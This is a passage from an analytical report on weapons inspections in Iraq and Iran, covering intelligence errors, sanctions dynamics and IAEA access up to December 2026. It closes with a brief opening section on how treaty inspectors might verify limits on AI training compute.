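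| Chemical | A few old shells and empty warheads; large gaps in the accounts | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | Powell: Iraq had 100 to 500 tons, on a "conservative estimate" | No stockpile; a few old, abandoned munitions |
| Biological | No weapons beyond the remains of destroyed bombs; anthrax unaccounted for | High confidence that Iraq had weapons | Powell: "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons | No stockpile; no full proof that Iraq had destroyed everything |
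| Missiles | Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit | Perhaps a few dozen hidden Scud-type missiles | Powell repeated the agencies' figure | No Scuds; designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km |

Powell gave the same numbers for chemical weapons as the agencies but left out the word "probably". Bush made his claim about the tubes in two major speeches, as Warrick (2003) pointed out in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* the day after ElBaradei rejected the claim. Even after the invasion, in May 2003, Powell cited Iraq's incomplete declaration as a sign that it had been hiding weapons, according to *With War in Iraq Over, Where Are the Weapons?* (Arms Control Today, 2003).

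Governments across Europe and the Middle East, including some that opposed the war, also wrongly suspected that Iraq had such weapons. They disagreed with Washington mainly about how certain this was and what to do about it.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group could search without the government's permission, read captured papers and question scientists in custody. David Kay, its first leader, told Congress in January 2004 that nearly everyone, himself included, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. In its main report that autumn, under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme. It thought that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents too, but could not document all of it, so some of the gaps Iraq had created in 1991 remained even under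 occupation.

The group confirmed that Iraq had broken the rules on missiles. Besides the Al Samoud 2, it found plans or designs for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had gone into production.

Saddam's intentions were harder to establish. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate so that the UN would lift sanctions. It found no written plan for this and relied heavily on what his captured aides told interrogators they had understood from him.

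The Iraqi records that Braut-Hegghammer read do not settle whether Saddam meant to restart his weapons programmes. After the inspectors left in 1998, some scientists proposed new weapons projects, and officials turned them down because the projects would violate UN resolutions. Saddam and other leaders repeatedly asked subordinates to confirm that Iraq had no active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they worried that they could not control their scientists, though she accepts that others could see the questions as interest in restarting the work. A ruler who meant to rebuild once sanctions ended would also have had good reason to forbid such projects in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewing the evidence at the end of 2003, called Iraq's programmes a long-term threat and said that the danger had not come from stockpiles. This seems a fair reading, but a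 long-term threat would have been a much weaker argument than stockpiles for invading in March 2003.

### How much an empty search should change a mind

A search that finds nothing, like a negative sample, should lower suspicion. How much it should do so depends on how often such searches catch real programmes. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 100 governments that all look as suspicious as Iraq did, 90 have a hidden programme. Inspectors search all 100, catch 90 per cent of the real programmes and never accuse an innocent government. They expose 81 programmes and find nothing in the other 19 countries, of which nine are guilty and ten are innocent. A country where they find nothing therefore still has a 9 in 19, or 47 per cent, chance of having a programme.

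In general, if p is the chance of guilt before the search and d is the share of real programmes that searches catch, the chance of guilt after an empty search is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 90 per cent, the results are:

| Share of real programmes that searches catch | Chance of guilt after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 89 per cent |
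| None | 90 per cent |

Two people could therefore start with the same suspicion, read the same report from Blix and reasonably reach very different conclusions. One who trusted the inspectors' methods would think Iraq about as likely to be innocent as guilty, while one who thought inspectors missed nine programmes in ten would hardly change their mind.

The last row describes belief in perfect concealment. If a government can hide everything, inspectors will find nothing whether it is guilty or not, so their report is not evidence either way. The believer may be right, but no search could show that he is wrong. Some people go further and become more suspicious when a site is empty, because they take it as a sign of a good clean-up. That can be reasonable for a single site with fresh soil on the ground, but it is a mistake as a general rule, because if finding weapons would make guilt more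 likely, finding none must make it at least slightly less likely.

Powell told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had cleaned up sites before inspections, and showed satellite pictures of trucks and munitions at a depot. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix answered on 14 February that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He said that Iraq had declared the depot and expected inspectors there, and that the pictures were taken several weeks apart.

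Making more visits helps only if the visits fail for different reasons. If each of UNMOVIC's 731 inspections had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a real programme, the chance that all of them would miss it would be less than 1 in 1,000. But a government that learns every target in advance can defeat all 731. This is why it mattered so much that UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM, saw no convincing sign of leaks.

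Inspectors are also more likely to catch some kinds of weapons programme than others. Uranium enrichment is much harder to hide than a few containers of anthrax, so ElBaradei's failure to find a nuclear programme should have counted as strong evidence that there was none, and UNMOVIC's failure to find anthrax as much weaker evidence. Officials who grouped both kinds of weapon together as "weapons of mass destruction" made this difference easy to miss, and made the nuclear threat seem more uncertain by mixing it with the biological one.

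Iraq's missing records raise a similar problem. They were a good reason to keep inspecting, but very weak evidence that the weapons still existed. Suppose Iraq would leave large gaps in its records 95 per cent of the time if it still had weapons, and 90 per cent of the time if it had secretly destroyed them. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise their estimate that Iraq had weapons from 50 to only about 51 per cent on learning of the gaps.

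A 90 per cent suspicion was defensible at first, because Iraq had lied for years about its nuclear, chemical and biological work. But by 2003 that suspicion rested partly on unreliable sources such as Curveball. When inspectors failed to find what the intelligence agencies had told them to look for, the agencies had reason to doubt their sources as well as the search.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq behaved as if it still had something to hide, which is hard to explain if it did not. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders expected to suffer whether they confessed or not. Continued denial would keep sanctions in place, but each new admission proved that earlier declarations had been false, which made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions.

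Iraqi leaders argued about whether to admit the biological programme early in 1995, when UNSCOM confronted them with evidence of it, including the missing growth medium. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit it, since Iraq had already admitted everything else. Kamel replied that they would then live with sanctions forever. Iraq had hidden the biological weapons in the figures for its chemical ones, so a confession would force inspectors to reopen every file. In July 1995 Iraq compromised by admitting that it had made germ agent but not that it had put any into weapons. This avoided reopening the accounts, but it was hard to believe that Iraq had made so much agent and never loaded it into a bomb.

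Kamel's prediction was largely right. When Iraq handed over the documents at the chicken farm that August, sceptical governments cited them as proof that the country was always hiding something. Iraqi leaders also had crimes to conceal. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the state had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials discussing disclosure among themselves often mentioned the Nuremberg trials. A full account of the secret destruction would have exposed the security services, which had carried out much of it.

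By 2002 Iraq's leaders feared that confessing to past deception would strengthen the case for war. Early that year they considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this might breach non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. In thousands of pages of correspondence, Braut-Hegghammer found no objection that it would reveal an active programme. When officials prepared the December 2002 declaration, they removed some historical details that Iraq had already given the UN, because they feared the details would look like evidence of a violation. The omissions made Iraq look less honest.

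Saddam's government also had trouble getting its own staff to cooperate. Senior ministers spent hours telling officials that the order to cooperate was genuine and that disobeying it would mean war. Early in 2003 the head of the directorate that dealt with the inspectors pleaded with his staff to comply, but only some did. Other staff had hidden valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, in places such as their gardens. Some hoped to sell them, and some were waiting for the government to fall. Foreign analysts tended to assume that Saddam controlled everything, so they took an engineer's private hoard or a stubborn official as evidence of his policy.

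Before inspectors arrived, the Iraqi government also told its staff to let them in, even without minders, and never to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication. It had no nerve gas and wanted to avoid misunderstandings, but to outsiders the ban looked like an order to remove evidence.

This is the best-documented explanation of Iraq's behaviour, but it depends partly on the papers and memories of Iraqi officials who had an interest in seeming cooperative. Braut-Hegghammer also says it is hard to see what more Iraq could have done by then, which is probably too generous. Blix found that Iraq made considerable efforts only in the last month and a half. If it had encouraged private interviews in December and supplied the names of those who destroyed the weapons, inspectors would have had time to question many more of them.

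### Whether Saddam was bluffing

Another common explanation for Iraq's behaviour is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years and had used chemical weapons to stop its attacks. If Iran learned that the weapons were gone, it might attack again. David Lake, a political scientist, argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that Saddam maintained uncertainty about the weapons to deter both Iran and Shia rebels at home. Inspectors had offered a similar explanation as early as 1992.

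Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. The Iraq Survey Group considered Iran the main reason for his interest in weapons of mass destruction.

Iraq never claimed to have banned weapons. It repeatedly denied having them, and by early 2003 it was digging up old bombs to prove it had none. Internal objections to publishing its declarations cited military secrecy only about missiles, and Braut-Hegghammer did not find this to be a central concern. She also points out that some of the people who concluded after the invasion that Iraq had been bluffing had already believed this in 1992, so their later conclusion adds little evidence. Saddam's ministers were unsure what to believe when he told them there were no weapons, which would be odd if they had all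 been taking part in a planned bluff.

Fear of Iran may still explain why Saddam was slow to open up in the 1990s and refused inspectors between 1998 and 2002. It explains his behavior in the winter of 2002–03 much less well, because by then the United States was massing troops on his border and was a much greater danger to him than Iran.

### Whether better evidence could have stopped the war

Whether the inspectors could have prevented the invasion depends partly on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two camps. One holds that American leaders invaded because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they sincerely feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. The other holds that they mainly wanted to preserve or extend American power and used the weapons as a pretext.

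The second camp can cite insiders. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later doubted that the weapons were the main cause of the war. Scott McClellan, a White House press secretary, thought that removing the threat was mainly a means of spreading democracy in the Middle East. If they were right, a cleaner report from Blix would have weakened the case for war without removing the reason for it. The first camp relies more on what senior officials said about their own motives, and those officials had reason to present the war as self-defence. But it can better explain why the invasion came after 2001 and not in 1998, when the inspectors left.

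Even if the fear was sincere, evidence might not have eased it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued on Duck of Minerva that the main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons that Washington only suspected it was developing. Lake replied that American leaders had no doubt. If they felt sure Iraq was guilty, they would have blamed an empty search on the inspectors, and there are signs that they did. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that some senior officials thought Blix was a liar.

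The inspectors' reports had more effect on other governments. Washington needed nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and no veto, for a resolution authorising force. Tierney shows that Washington tried hard to influence what the inspectors wrote, with very little success. Without a finding that Iraq was an immediate threat, it could not persuade enough members, and it invaded without the resolution. The inspectors could report what they found, but the Council had given them no power over how anyone responded.

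Information that contradicted the American case was also available in the United States before the war. Kaufmann concludes in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that public debate failed to use it. This suggests that a lack of evidence was not the only problem. The IAEA had explained the tubes and exposed the Niger documents as forgeries before the invasion, but neither finding delayed it.

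More time might have helped more than further evidence. Blix thought Iraq's late proposals could have resolved the open questions within months, at least in substance. When Rolf Ekéus went to the White House in early February 2003, there was a proposal for "coercive inspections", in which a multinational force would back up the inspectors. Jessica Mathews, who had devised the plan, thought it better than war but admitted that many would find it "too long, too frustrating and too uncertain" (Responsible Statecraft, 2023).

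## What followed detection: sanctions, force and the loss of access

Blix and ElBaradei could tell the Security Council what they had found in Iraq, but only governments could reward or punish anyone for it. Inspection agencies have no troops and cannot impose or lift sanctions. The first lesson UNMOVIC listed in 2007 was that inspections need both unity among the Council's five permanent members and military, economic and political pressure behind them. Any of the five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a resolution.

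### How the Council divided over Iraq

In 1991 all five permanent members of the Security Council voted for resolution 687, and Iraq had just lost a war to a coalition that could resume it. The embargo also hurt, because Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war. Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on Saddam Hussein's recordings of his own meetings, describes how this pressure changed Saddam's mind. Just after the war he ordered his engineers to resume work on centrifuges, and they brought equipment out of hiding. Once the Council had threatened renewed force, he admitted inspectors and had his chemical and biological weapons destroyed in secret. The secrecy caused years of trouble, but without the pressure he might well have kept the weapons.

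The permanent members soon disagreed about when to end the sanctions. France and Russia wanted to lift them gradually, as Iraq complied. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first, as paragraph 22 of the resolution required. France and Russia also had commercial reasons, since Iraq owed both money.

In October 1994, after a disappointing report from UNSCOM, Saddam tried to widen the split in the Security Council by moving Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait. He told his advisers that he wanted to get the sanctions lifted, and he hoped to trade the troops' withdrawal for relief. The United States kept the Council united, and Saddam backed down.

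Three years later Saddam Hussein had more success, because the Security Council was divided. In October 1997 it threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling abroad if they kept obstructing inspectors, but France, Russia and China abstained. Within days Iraq demanded that American inspectors leave. French aircraft had joined the United States and Britain in bombing Iraq in January 1993, after earlier obstruction, but the Americans and British bombed alone at the end of 1998.

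### The bombing of December 1998

On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with UNSCOM and the IAEA. On 14 November, under threat of American and British air strikes, it promised to resume cooperating, but it then obstructed the inspectors again. They left on 16 December, just before four days of bombing began.

UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iraq then refused to let them back. Pauly, like many people, wrongly writes that Saddam "kicked out" the inspectors. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, thought the bombing was meant to force Iraq to cooperate fully but had the opposite result. Tariq Aziz later said that sanctions had been enough, and that having inspectors as well had been too much.

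The bombing damaged buildings, but it also deprived outsiders of their best source of information, the UN weapons inspectors. None worked in Iraq for almost four years, and Curveball's story of mobile germ factories spread during that time.

### What Iraq did when nobody was watching

The gap also provides a rough test of whether monitoring had deterred Iraq. UNMOVIC believed it had, chiefly because of the missile programme:

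| Period | UN inspectors | Banned missile work | Chemical weapons production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1994 | Searching; monitoring not yet complete | Secret projects, including an attempt to copy gyroscopes | None |
| Late 1994–1998 | Searching and monitoring | Projects halted, but Iraq still tried to buy guidance parts | None |
| 1999–2002 | Absent | Work on missiles that exceeded the range limit | None found |
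| November 2002–March 2003 | Searching and monitoring | UNMOVIC supervises the destruction of missiles | None found |

The missile work fits UNMOVIC's claim well, because sanctions applied in all four periods. UNMOVIC also credits a system for tracking dual-use imports, which made it harder for Iraq to buy equipment for one purpose and use it for another.

The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had resumed making nerve agents after inspectors left in 1998, which suggests that inspections were not the main restraint on its chemical programme. Saddam still wanted the sanctions lifted, and the discovery of a new chemical plant would have ended any hope of that. Missile work was less risky because resolution 687 allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so the factories could operate openly. Monitoring probably made the most difference for missiles, because Iraq could exceed the range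 limit a little at a time.

### A threat needs a promise

A government has little reason to obey a threat if it expects the same punishment whatever it does. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. To coerce a government, others must convince it both that they will punish defiance and that they will stop punishing it if it complies.

A small calculation shows why the promise matters so much. Suppose that complying would cost a government k, in weapons, pride or secrets, and that the punishment costs it P. It expects the punishment with probability q if it defies and r if it complies. Complying then costs k + rP on average, and defying costs qP, so the government should comply only if:

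(q − r) × P > k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 10, q is 0.9 and r is 0.1. The left-hand side is then 8, so the government will give up anything it values at less than 8. If it comes to believe that punishment will probably continue even if it complies, r rises to 0.8 and the left-hand side falls to 1. Doubling the punishment would raise the left-hand side only to 2. Keeping the original punishment and restoring the government's belief in the promise would bring it back to 8.

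On Pauly's account, Iraq's r rose throughout the 1990s. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and had not received "even a piece of bread" in exchange. But Iraq was still hiding its nuclear documents and its germ programme at the time. It later made real concessions and still got no relief. It accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, and the CIA later judged that it had hoped this would end the sanctions at once.

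Early in 1995 Saddam was angry to hear that inspectors had new questions about missiles. He said that if they closed a file and then went looking for its key, they had never closed it. His science adviser, Amir al-Sa'adi, compared waiting for sanctions relief to the eight-year war with Iran, which Iraqis had expected to end each year. By 1996 Saddam was telling his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

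American officials gave Saddam good reason to think that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made seeking the overthrow of Saddam's government American policy. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that his strategy could work only if a disarmed Iraq could count on relief from sanctions, and that granting it was too politically risky for any American leader. Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked the administration if it had loosened the sanctions significantly.

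If the United States lifted the sanctions, Saddam would have oil money again, and he could not easily prove that he would not spend it on weapons. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, said in 2003 that sanctions had worked in the sense that Saddam never rebuilt his conventional army. Sanctions can keep a country weak without any promise to end them, but without that promise they give the country no reason to cooperate with inspectors.

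Pauly builds on Braut-Hegghammer's idea of the "cheater's dilemma", in which Iraq expected to suffer whether it confessed or denied. He thinks her account blames Iraq's mismanagement too much, and that the dilemma also depended on a coalition that treated each new admission as grounds for more suspicion.

### Whether the threats were too weak

Other scholars argue that Iraq resisted because Saddam did not fear the threats enough. He and the people around him shifted the hardship of sanctions onto ordinary Iraqis and profited from loopholes. He also doubted that the United States would accept the casualties of a ground war. On this view, tighter sanctions or a more credible threat of invasion would have worked.

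If that were right, we would expect Saddam to have told his advisers that he could live with the sanctions or that the Americans were bluffing. The recordings contain some of this. A week before the final break in 1998, his vice-president Taha Ma'ruf said the Americans would not invade, because their reputation was fading in Somalia and elsewhere. Saddam agreed that a full war was unlikely, but he expected bombing, told the others to prepare for the worst, and went ahead with the break anyway.

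At the same meeting he complained that Iraq had taken three years to carry out 95 per cent of what the UN wanted, and that the last 5 per cent might take ten more. He assured his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". He may have blamed the Americans partly to excuse his deceptions, and few people in the room would have contradicted him. But he had no obvious reason to lie to his inner circle about the weapons while asking them to accept bombing.

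The concessions that followed Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 are also hard to explain by fear of punishment. The CIA thought that international support for the sanctions was fading that summer, and Saddam had felt confident enough in July to threaten to end cooperation. Yet within weeks Iraq admitted far more than it ever had. After the defection, Kamel could tell the inspectors everything anyway, so Iraq had less to lose by confessing, which the formula represents as a lower k.

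The best evidence that a threat can work without trusted promises comes from November 2002, when Iraq readmitted inspectors as the United States prepared to invade. Iraq had less reason than ever to trust American promises, and Pauly concedes that his theory fails in this case. The threat of invasion was much larger than the sanctions and air strikes that had failed to obtain access. But Iraq also had very little left to give up by then, which made it easier to comply, and the threat could not make it hand over weapons it didn't have.

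In February 2003 Husam Amin, the Iraqi official in charge of dealing with the inspectors, told Blix in Baghdad that war would come whatever anyone did. He was probably right. The final American ultimatum demanded that Saddam leave the country, and President Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if he did. The strength of a threat clearly mattered in Iraq, but after about 1996 a stronger threat without a believable promise was unlikely to get much more cooperation from Saddam.

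### Iran: from referral to a bargain

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. MyJoyOnline notes that this took two resolutions, as it would again twenty years later. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in response to the referral, so inspectors lost access to workshops and research sites just as the dispute became more serious. Iran was enriching uranium in a single cascade of 164 centrifuges in April 2006 and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by the end of 2013.

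The 2015 deal replaced these demands with an exchange. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. It cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000, stopped enriching at Fordow, and filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps.

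The deal let inspectors follow the whole production chain. They monitored uranium from the mines and mills onwards, watched workshops that made centrifuge rotors, and used instruments in the pipes at Natanz to measure enrichment continuously. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors had a fair chance of noticing if uranium or centrifuge parts were diverted to such a plant, even though inspectors at Natanz could not have found the plant itself.

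Until 2019 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water, which some reactors use. The agency had closed its formal inquiry into Iran's pre-2003 work in December 2015 without settling what Iran had done, and it found the uranium traces at Turquzabad and elsewhere only later.

The negotiators also designed the deal so that Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, as they could in an ordinary vote. If a member of the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the Security Council would have 30 days to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and the old sanctions would then return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month.

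Iran had no comparable protection. If the United States broke the deal, Iran could only stop complying too. President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was complying. He objected to the deal's terms, saying that the limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its armed allies in the region. Iranian officials could conclude that even verified compliance would not keep the sanctions off.

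Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits step by step. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, it started enriching to 60 per cent. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), published in the American newspaper *The Jewish Press*, accuses Iran of amassing far more of this uranium than it could plausibly need for civilian purposes. The American withdrawal explains why Iran looked for leverage, but the uranium it chose to produce as leverage was very close to bomb material.

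### What the inspectors lost in 2021

In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. The IAEA could still visit declared enrichment plants, but it lost access to the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges. Cameras kept recording there for a time, but Iran would not hand over the recordings until the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022 Iran had many of the cameras removed.

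The gap in the record is hard to repair because inspectors who return to a workshop cannot count the machines that have already been moved out. If a workshop had made 100 centrifuges a month, an invented rate, between February 2021 and June 2025, it would have made about 5,200, more than Fordow was built to hold. Without records to trace these machines, inspectors would not know whether Iran had installed them at declared plants, scrapped them or stored them for a secret plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot give a figure for Iran's centrifuges.

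In the same month, Iran stopped following the rule requiring it to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and this kind of safeguards agreement that does not follow it.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to explain undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, two days before the fighting stopped.

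The board's finding did not authorize anyone to use force. Israel said it struck Iran to stop it from building a bomb. The strikes ended the inspections that had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium. As in Iraq in 1998, the inspectors left for their own safety and the government then kept them out. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In Cairo on 9 September, Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared plants, including the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency report that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, which Iranian officials had already called void. Iran formally ended the agreement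 on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium.

The IAEA then tried to address the most urgent questions one at a time. In February 2026 it told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to check what was inside. It also asked to see the plans of the new Isfahan plant, and offered to look at them in an office in Tehran if inspectors could not visit the site. Iran replied that both places had come under illegal attack.

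Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again.

### The position in early December 2026

The war that began on 28 February has not formally ended. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June. That month, Grossi said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted they could do so only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The memorandum soon collapsed. TASS's *US waiting for Iran's next move on ending war* reports that the United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States has since relied mainly on sanctions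 and a naval blockade.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA judges that the attacks of June 2025 left 13 of them undamaged. But in the quarter covered by its latest report, the agency visited only Bushehr. That power station runs on Russian fuel, so inspectors there can learn very little about Iran's enriched uranium. In the quarter before the board met in September, inspectors had no access to any nuclear facility.

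The usual figure for Iran's stock of its most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, is from 13 June 2025. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of that and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The true amount could now be lower, because bombing may have destroyed some, or higher, if Iran has enriched more at a secret site. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor.

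The agency also still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium. In October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Satellite images can support that statement for known buildings, but they can't show what is happening inside a tunnel.

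The IAEA says it cannot conclude that no declared material in Iran has been diverted to other uses. Libnanews rightly warns that this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. In 2003, governments blurred the same distinction over Iraq's unaccounted-for anthrax.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. The referral is unlikely to produce new measures, because Russia and China can veto them and the sanctions that the 2015 procedure could restore are already back. In November the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections. Arab News reports that the agency acknowledged the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but still called access urgent.

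Neither side has moved much since the board met again on 19 November. Two days later, Araghchi said that giving up the enriched uranium was a red line. In early December, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that mediators were still trying to restart negotiations. On 4 December Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable, and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

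### Who ended the inspections

Iran blames its attackers for the loss of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran had already told the agency in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It also complains that the IAEA has never condemned the strikes. On the day the bombing began, Grossi did repeat that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he recalled agency resolutions under which armed attacks on peaceful ones violate the UN Charter.

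The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that Iran did. Their joint statement, published by the UK government (2026), cites the agency's view that no technical or safety problem prevents inspectors from entering the damaged plants, and that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. A second statement, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), says the board repeatedly put off the referral for more than a year to give Iran time to change course. All four countries had played a part in the dispute. The United States had left the 2015 deal and bombed the plants, and Britain, France and Germany had restored the UN sanctions.

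Each side is right about a different part of the loss of access. Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021, four years before the bombing, although the United States had broken the deal first. Inspectors were still working at the enrichment plants until the day Israel attacked, so the attack ended their visits there, and Iran has kept them out since. Active fighting is a good reason to postpone a visit, but the fighting had stopped for most of the eight months between the two wars. Iran could also have sent the agency the written report it owed on the damaged plants and their uranium without letting anyone in.

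### How inspection can expose a state to attack

That written report would have had to say where the uranium was. Iran's mission in Vienna argued on 18 November 2026 that others could use inspectors' information to choose targets. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suspected that the request for access was really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Both fears were plausible, given what had happened to UNSCOM's data.

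The danger that inspections will help an attacker varies by site. Natanz and Fordow had been on public maps for years, so inspectors going there revealed little about where to aim. An undisclosed plant, or a stock of uranium that fits in a few dozen cylinders, is protected mainly because outsiders don't know where it is. A damaged plant is in between, since the attacker knows its location but not what survived. Inspection is therefore riskiest for Iran at the sites and stocks that inspectors most need to check.

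For the same reason, outsiders can't learn much about Iran's motives from its refusal to open Isfahan. A government afraid of another attack would hide the uranium, and so would one planning to build a bomb. It is harder to explain by fear of targeting why Iran also refuses to admit inspectors to undamaged sites whose locations are well known, such as the research reactor in Tehran. The refusal could still be a bargaining tactic, since access is one of the few things Iran has left to trade.

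Openness has a mixed record of protecting countries from attack, though *The Jewish Press* argues that it is the surest protection. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that was under IAEA safeguards. Saddam responded by spending more on his nuclear programme and hiding it better, and told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Iraq had let inspectors in almost everywhere by the time the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that year, and in 2011 American and European aircraft helped to overthrow its government, though because of its treatment of a rebellion, not its weapons. But nobody bombed Iran's nuclear plants while the 2015 deal was fully in force, and any other attacks that openness prevented would have left little evidence.

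Iran's leaders now share Saddam's doubt about American promises. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December 2026 that Iran had been attacked three times during negotiations, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. Iran wants a guarantee against further attacks before it resumes talks. Its opponents have reason to fear that it would use the time to enrich the uranium further in a plant they have never seen.

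Sending the uranium abroad, as Iran did with most of its stock in 2015, would ease both fears. Inspectors could weigh it in another country without learning anything about Iranian tunnels, and Iran could not turn it into a bomb. But Iran would lose its main bargaining asset before it could be sure of getting anything in return.

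## Inspecting the states and companies that build AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, but researchers are working out how inspectors could check compliance with one. Most of their proposals concern training, in which a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a model. The model is the program that answers questions or carries out tasks. A government or company that broke such a treaty would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff, much as Iraq hid its calutrons.

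### What the proposals borrow from weapons inspections

In 2023, Baker was cautiously hopeful about checking AI. He studied checks on nuclear non-proliferation, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and bans on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each kind. Each had replaced a weaker system, and Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon before 1991 pushed governments to strengthen the IAEA's. He therefore advised starting with an incomplete system for AI, with powers that governments could extend quickly. But inspectors can still learn little from a system with no known failures if a country can leave it, as Iran left the stronger IAEA system in 2021.

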